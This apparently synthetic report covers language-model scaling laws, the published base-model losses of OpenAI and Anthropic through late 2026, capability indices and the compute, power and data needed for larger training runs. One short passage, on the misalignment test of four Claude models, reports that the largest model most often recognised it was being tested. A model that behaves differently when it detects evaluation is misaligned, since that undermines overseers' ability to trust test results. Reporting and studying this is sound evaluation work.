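Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, with the rest of the probability on text that is not an option. A larger model gives these two options 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, but the model's answer has changed from right to wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong options change, and the loss on the right answer does not contain that information.

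Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly each question's score correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when they divided that probability by the total probability of the available options. Marking answers as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not restore the correlation lost by comparing the right answer with the wrong options.

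This explains much of the noise in individual questions. A benchmark's average can be more predictable, because many of the reversals on single questions can cancel out. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that averages over several tasks are more predictable than accuracy on many individual tasks, and that measures based on the probability of the text usually give smoother trends than accuracy.

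### How many tasks follow a simple trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved along a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to interpret, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

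The trends also depended on choices that might seem minor. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using the question-answering task CoQA. RedPajama looked better when they measured the models' loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

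Later work reports much better results. Krajewski's average error was two points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99%. Even ordinary S-shaped curves had an average error of only 3.56% on the same tasks.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A task on which scores never change has no useful trend, but a forecast of "no change" will be almost exactly right. The average error can therefore be low even if many tasks are irregular. The neural network is also given the model's accuracy so far, which makes forecasting easier than it is for a run that has not begun. Krajewski's team used one recipe, popular benchmarks and runs already above chance. The 39% figure is a fair warning against expecting a straight line on a task picked at random, but developers who control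 the recipe and choose their measurements can make considerably better predictions.

### How far small experiments transfer

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that very small models have a poor reputation as guides to large ones mostly because of careless tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

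Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers tune every size equally lightly, the small models will therefore look worse than they are, which bends the fitted curve. Faults at the small end of the range similarly distorted Kaplan's estimate of the best model size.

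Even with good tuning, the fitted laws held for only about an order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that, fits to different samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, mostly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. For example, the researchers compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. The fits implied that the trailing design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

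Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments to choose between designs rather than to predict abilities. Among models trained on the same data, loss tracks ability, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, whatever abilities come with that loss. This approach does not work for choosing between data sets. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that experiments on small models alone can never establish that their results carry over to larger ones, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

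### What a forecaster has to know beforehand

The successful forecasts differ most in what the researchers needed besides a series of small training runs.

| What they forecast | Gap in compute | Error | What else they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000 times | no figure published | nothing |
| Delphi's loss | 300 times | 0.2% | nothing |
| GPT-4's success at coding | 1,000 times | no figure published; one group of six missed | problems that small models sometimes solve |
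| Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | slightly too low | older, larger models |
| Accuracy on 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average | scores already above chance |
| Rare successes (Hu and colleagues) | 2.6 times | 0.05% to 19% of the true rate | up to 100,000 attempts per problem |
| The loss at which scores start to rise (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | less than 0.1 | training examples for the task |
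| Accuracy on GSM8K (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | less than 3 points | worked solutions and a teacher model |

Average loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. With a fixed training recipe, forecasts have held for models using hundreds to thousands of times more compute than the small ones. Benchmark scores can be predicted to within a few points for models using up to about ten times more compute, if the small models already score above chance. Successful forecasts over larger gaps, for GPT-4 and Llama 3, involved selected problems or a benchmark on which scores were near the maximum. To predict an ability that small models seem to lack, a forecaster has to find early signs of it in those models, and the methods that predict furthest ahead require the most outside help.

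Each of these methods also requires a named task and a way to score it. Developers can use them to estimate when a model will be able to solve a certain kind of programming problem, but not to discover an ability that nobody has thought to test. Even on a task that people are already tracking, such as Hindsight Neglect, the trend can reverse.

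## Frontier models from 2022 to 2026: loss and capability over time

Commercial releases are the only evidence of what happened in the largest scale-ups, but they differ in more than scale, whereas researchers can keep the training recipe fixed in a forecasting experiment. Developers have also stopped publishing the size and training compute of most of their models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made this evidence easier to interpret by publishing the losses of their base models.

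### OpenAI's losses

The table gives the losses of some OpenAI models on the company's held-out code, as reported by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
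| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | autumn 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

METR's two fitted lines show loss falling by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, but the earlier decline was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a year or less, and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4. The rate since February 2026 is seven times the average for 2022 to 2025, but at most about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

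The factor of seven is also uncertain. According to 机器之心, METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their fit. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, more than a year's progress at the old rate.

### Why a slowdown was the natural expectation

Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a company that multiplies its training compute by four every year and changes nothing else would see its loss fall by less each year. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so four times the compute removes about 22%. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157, the loss would fall by 0.035 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.021 in the third. To keep the loss falling by the same amount each year, the company would have to multiply its compute by a larger factor each time.

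In this example, no amount of compute could make the loss fall seven times faster, because seven times 22% is more than 100% of the reducible loss. Faster spending after a period of steady scaling with a fixed recipe therefore can't explain OpenAI's curve. Unless the measurement is wrong, OpenAI must have fallen behind the pace its resources allowed and then caught up, or found a much better recipe, or both.

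### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December 2026 with the losses of Anthropic's models. These are some of the values 机器之心 took from the charts.

| Model | Date | Loss of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
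| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so only the slopes can be compared. These numbers do not show that Anthropic's models predict text better than OpenAI's.

The ratio of a company's later slope to its earlier slope is a safer comparison, because a change of units would affect both slopes equally. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is roughly twice the earlier one, or about one and a half times if the unreleased model is excluded. Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, but by much less than OpenAI's.

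### What could have bent OpenAI's curve

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small.

OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary puts more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict and raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which makes the early line too flat and exaggerates the sevenfold speed-up. But the tokenizer change came in 2024, so it cannot have produced a bend in February 2026.

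Loss can also shift because of choices that have little to do with how good the finished model is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions how the learning rate falls at the end of training, additional training objectives, and test text formatted differently from the training text. A small difference in loss between two models may therefore mean little. The drop from about 0.90 to 0.76 is too large to dismiss on these grounds alone, and Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, on different code.

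The most specific explanation comes from gw, a pseudonymous critic of METR's analysis, who argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its previous pretraining runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three or four months, which is consistent with the five or six months that gw counts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

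The published losses fit this account well. OpenAI reached 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but o3 and GPT-5.2 had higher losses, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, only matched GPT-4.5. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in about 20 months. That is roughly 0.07 a year, about three times the old rate, and nearly all of the fall came at the end. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, though without claiming to have proved it, and thinks METR should have included it. If it is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute.

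OpenAI has not published the compute used to train these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models took less than about 2.6 times the compute of a model that scored far below them.

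According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which has made a training run's total compute a much poorer guide to ability than its loss. Anthropic still needs a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So, at least at Anthropic, a steeper loss curve is not good evidence of a much larger final run.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. That would fit a bend in early 2026, when coding agents were far better than two years earlier. But the release of a backlog would produce the same bend, and a better recipe looks the same on a loss chart whether people or AI agents found it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which improvements depended on AI assistance, and neither company has published that.

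### The same loss, very different ability

A model's loss does not measure what later training adds. To compare finished models, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI. The losses below are comparable only between models from the same company.

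| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's, a gap well outside the margins of error Epoch gives for the two models. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about ten points lower. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores more than ten points above the first.

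Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do this too. Some of the gain comes from the extra computation models do while answering. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the record does not show how much each contributed.

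Over longer periods, the capability gap between models with similar loss becomes very large. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 153 in December 2025, though their losses were almost the same. GPT-5.5 scored 159, 21 points more than GPT-4.5 at a similar loss.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examines models with downloadable weights, for which anyone can calculate the loss. It estimates how fast the ECI of reasoning models rose when the perplexity of the base model stayed the same. The ECI rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous training text. About half of the recent progress in these models therefore did not require a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading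 closed models.

Lower loss may still matter in ways that the index does not capture. The index gives a model credit for answers it reached by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, but this reasoning does not lower its measured loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. METR published the hypothesis on 5 December in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Consistent with this hypothesis, OpenAI observed that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, according to 机器之心.

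Pachocki thinks that developers can also use loss to anticipate abilities that no benchmark has yet revealed, because they can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But he identified the 0.76 threshold only after the mathematics results. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. One threshold from one company is also not enough evidence that the same loss would have sufficed with the weaker reinforcement learning of 2024.

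### Whether ability sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of ability for a change of pace. Two were ECI and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Epoch built the other two from individual benchmark questions, one index for mathematics and one for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For the mathematics index, it assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

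σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Fitting all the answers together gives every model an ability score even if the models did not all take the same tests.

Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and judged each by how well it predicted the next six months of data from the earlier data alone. Progress on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all clearly sped up. The best description was one line for ordinary models and, after a step up, a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the change may not have happened all at once.

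WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared them for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in writing or legal advice may have been slower.

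By September 2026, Epoch AI had more data, which showed that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models before them. The trend line for reasoning models also began about five points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so it divided the two groups partly by date. An earlier Epoch analysis, which went back to 2021, found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Both analyses found that the rate roughly doubled, so the doubling is better established than its exact timing.

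The industry trend also hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when that pace roughly doubled. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks whether both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it a year later. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so this explanation is at least as good as the one based on coding agents.

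Time horizons also rose faster. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), and later a doubling about every three and a half months (tenfold growth a year) for models released from 2024 onwards. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

Some of this acceleration may come from measuring ability by how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.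 Models that improved at a constant rate would pass through the easier range quickly, and their time horizon would appear to jump.

Errors in the human times are a smaller problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be another source of bias.

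None of these changes in pace matches the bend in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to the record-setting models up to June 2026, and the line passes close to each of the latest ones.

| New record on ECI | Date | Score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
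| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

No other model in the data had passed Fable 5 by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. The largest drops in loss came later, with models that Epoch had not yet scored, though Anthropic's figures cover some of them. On AECI, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and the unreleased November model scored 186.3, according to 机器之心.

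That is a gain of 16 points in five months, but AECI points are smaller than ECI points at the top of the scale. From o3 to Fable 5, AECI rises by 21 points and ECI by 15. After a rough conversion, the gain is nearly 30 ECI points a year, about twice Epoch's rate. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's rate, because it starts with a released model and ends with one still in the laboratory. Even so, it suggests that capability, at least at Anthropic, improved faster in the second half of 2026.

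Progress on benchmarks is getting harder to track. The full title of METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 is one of the two releases that come closest to natural experiments in model size. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as a much larger model than GPT-4o, and it was met with disappointment. OpenAI has not published its parameter count or training compute.

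By the measures available now, the extra scale did help. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, a gain that would take about 15 months at METR's early rate but took OpenAI nine. Its ECI score was almost nine points higher than GPT-4o's and about two points above the trend for non-reasoning models, although that two-point difference is within the margin of error. A user who compared GPT-4.5 only with earlier non-reasoning models should have seen a fairly large improvement.

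But people also compared it with reasoning models. o1 had come out two months earlier and scored five points more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored four points more. For problems with checkable answers, a smaller base model with reasoning training had become the better choice. The disappointment is therefore weak evidence that scaling had stopped improving models, and better evidence that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to raise benchmark scores.

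GPT-4 was received differently partly because it had no such rival. According to Epoch AI, it led the ECI for about a year, while the longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Companies now release models so often that even a large scale-up has little time to stand out.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model with it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Observers described it as a large advance, especially at agentic coding, in which a model works on a program over many steps. Its base model had a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025.

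Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos Preview either. Its price was about five times that of Anthropic's previous best models, so some outsiders have inferred that it has about five times as many parameters. This is a guess, because price also reflects demand and profit margins. McCandlish said that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP but did not name the exceptions, which could include Mythos Preview.

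METR argued that a single jump at Mythos could not explain the data in its chart of AECI scores, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. However, METR was not allowed to publish most of the underlying data, and dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed points was a Mythos model, so the chart is not enough to distinguish a jump at Mythos from a lasting change of pace.

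The advance also looks larger within Anthropic's series than across the industry. Claude Fable 5, which has the same base loss as Mythos Preview, scored nearly five points more on ECI than Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier. Non-reasoning models, at their old pace, would have taken nine months to improve that much. But Fable 5 scored less than one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and lay almost exactly on Epoch's trend.

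### What the releases cannot separate

GPT-5.5 combined a base about as good as GPT-4.5's with later reinforcement learning and scored 21 points more. This is only weak evidence that size helps only when a developer adds reasoning training, because the two models were released 14 months apart and reinforcement learning improved a great deal in that time. GPT-5.5 may also have reached the same loss with a smaller network and better data. The effect of size is also hard to isolate in Mythos Preview, which differed from earlier Claude models in its data, training methods and date as well as its size.

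Anthropic ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. According to 机器之心, it put four models of increasing size, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, through the same round of later training. Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4 on AECI, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. The larger base model thus added two points, far less than reinforcement learning had added between GPT-4o and o3.

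Anthropic also gave all four models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with no abrupt change. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

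## Estimates of what another 10x, 100x or 1000x would require

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so "ten times more" usually means ten times an estimate. The largest estimate in Epoch AI's database is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which charts the database. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest known training run has grown about 47-fold in three and a half years.

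The estimate could be badly wrong. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI estimates compute from details of the model or hardware when it has them, but sometimes has to infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch's 90% intervals range from a factor of 3 either way for the most reliable estimates to a factor of 31 for the least. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so an unlisted run could be larger.

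Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had expected Anthropic's next large model to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. After McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov lowered the estimate to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

### Chips, power, money and text

The usual unit for counting AI chips is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its speed on paper as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed, and 40% is a common assumption. The share has varied by less than a factor of two in six years, according to the online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. In a four-month run, which lasts about 10.4 million seconds, one chip therefore performs

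1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.04 × 10⁷ ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing GPT-6 Astra's total by this number gives about 115,000 chips. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* equates 200,000 H100s with 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

The next clusters would use newer chips than H100s. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov writes that Nvidia's newer Rubin racks hold 144 processors and draw about 225 kilowatts. Nesov puts each processor's speed at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, and 8-bit operations should run at about half that speed. A rack might cost $5 million, including its share of the data centre, according to another online comment, *Spending tens of billions of dollars to build clusters*.

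The last two rows of the table use C ≈ 6ND and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give C ≈ 120N², so parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute.

| | GPT-6 Astra | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁸ | 9.4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 chips for four months | 115,000 | 1.15 million | 11.5 million | 115 million |
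| Power with H100s | 0.17 GW | 1.7 GW | 17 GW | 170 GW |
| Rubin racks for four months | 180 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| Power with Rubin racks | 0.04 GW | 0.4 GW | 4 GW | 40 GW |
| Cost of building the Rubin cluster | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $90 billion | $900 billion |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 8.9 trillion | 28 trillion | 89 trillion |
| Training tokens | 56 trillion | 177 trillion | 560 trillion | 1,770 trillion |

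A single company can already assemble the chips for a tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so the site could finish the tenfold run in roughly two months.

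With the hardware in operation at the end of 2025, a training run 100 times larger would have occupied most or nearly all of the world's AI chips for four months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at that time at 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI's chips made up 10% to 15%. On Rubin chips, the run would draw about twice the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's whole fleet used then.

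The costs in the table may be too low. The comment that supplied the price of a Rubin rack also contains an estimate for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the Nvidia generation after Rubin, using slower 16-bit operations. That would take 30,000 racks at about $12 million each, or $360 billion. At that rate, the hundredfold cluster would cost $170 billion and the thousandfold one $1.7 trillion. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

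A cluster outlasts the run, though. If it lasts four years, a four-month run uses up a twelfth of its value. Excluding electricity, that comes to $0.75 billion for 10x, $7.5 billion for 100x and $75 billion for 1000x. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate, on a similar basis, that today's most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

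Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, is the best-known study of whether the physical resources will exist. It concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, should be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months, and that a single company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the available chips, or of the data-centre power spread over several sites.

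The study examines four bottlenecks, including power, how many advanced chips factories can make, and how much training data exists. It estimates that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that companies could exceed that by linking distant sites. This agrees with the table, where the hundredfold run takes 4 gigawatts.

The fourth is the delay as signals pass between chips. Training updates the model in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Within a step, signals have to pass through every layer of the network and back. Extra chips can process more text in each step, but they can't remove these waits, and beyond some point more text per step improves the model little. A large enough run would therefore take too long no matter how many chips it used.

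Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 210 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. That is enough for another hundredfold increase, but a thousandfold increase would need almost five times as much. To reach the figure by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. It has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, and at that rate it would reach the figure around the middle of 2031. Nesov's more detailed projection, made before the news from Anthropic, has 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031. Epoch AI's figure still looks attainable, perhaps a year late.

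### The supply of text

Nesov expects that a 2028 training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use 4.5 times as much text as will be available, and that the 2031 run could use 15 times as much. Nesov assumes that the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter, because models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token need more text. At that ratio, both shortfalls imply a stock of about 200 trillion usable tokens.

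With that stock, the tenfold run in the table could make one pass through the data, while the hundredfold run would make nearly three and the thousandfold run nearly nine. Nine passes is beyond the point where Chai and Xiong found that repeats had lost half their average value. With Nesov's higher ratio, even the tenfold run would need three passes.

A developer short of text can also enlarge the model. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between enlarging the model and repeating the text, so the 2031 model has about four times the ideal number of parameters and is trained on its text about four times. This keeps the compute useful, but the larger model costs more to run.

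The figure of 200 trillion is an assumption. A commenter on Nesov's projection points out that outsiders don't know how much data the laboratories hold, which may include images, video and the code of users on subsidised plans. The same commenter recommends a newer scaling law, fitted to the Farseer runs. Under that law, larger runs need more tokens per parameter, which would make the data shortage worse.

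Developers also train models on text that other models have written. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But the essay notes that this kind of copying reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without making the best models more capable, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that trained the larger model.

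Patel and Han consider it an open question whether synthetic text can extend the supply of training text without making models worse. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, because there is no second internet to train on and there is a limit to how well developers can select text from the existing one. They have no particular reason to think this will happen.

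### Whether growth will slow

The time to each multiple depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Where it has occurred | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | frontier language-model runs since 2020 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.3 times | the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 3.0 times | the largest run, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
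| 2.5 times | the capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI, the second from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the last from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The more recent rates are lower. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports growth of 2.6 times over the latest year. Growth in the compute used for the largest training run has slowed more. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, and GPT-6 Astra took less than twice as much 14 months later.

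Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold.

The reason is that a company that starts early commits itself to older chips and methods. Suppose that the amount a day of training can achieve grows at a rate g, and the company wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of length L then achieves an amount proportional to

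L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. If chips, budgets and methods together improve tenfold a year, g is 2.3 and the best length is about five months. At threefold a year, it is about eleven months. Faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile.

Money is the other obvious limit. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. If it tripled three more times, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, about what the thousandfold cluster would cost. Investors would need to see very large revenue well before then.

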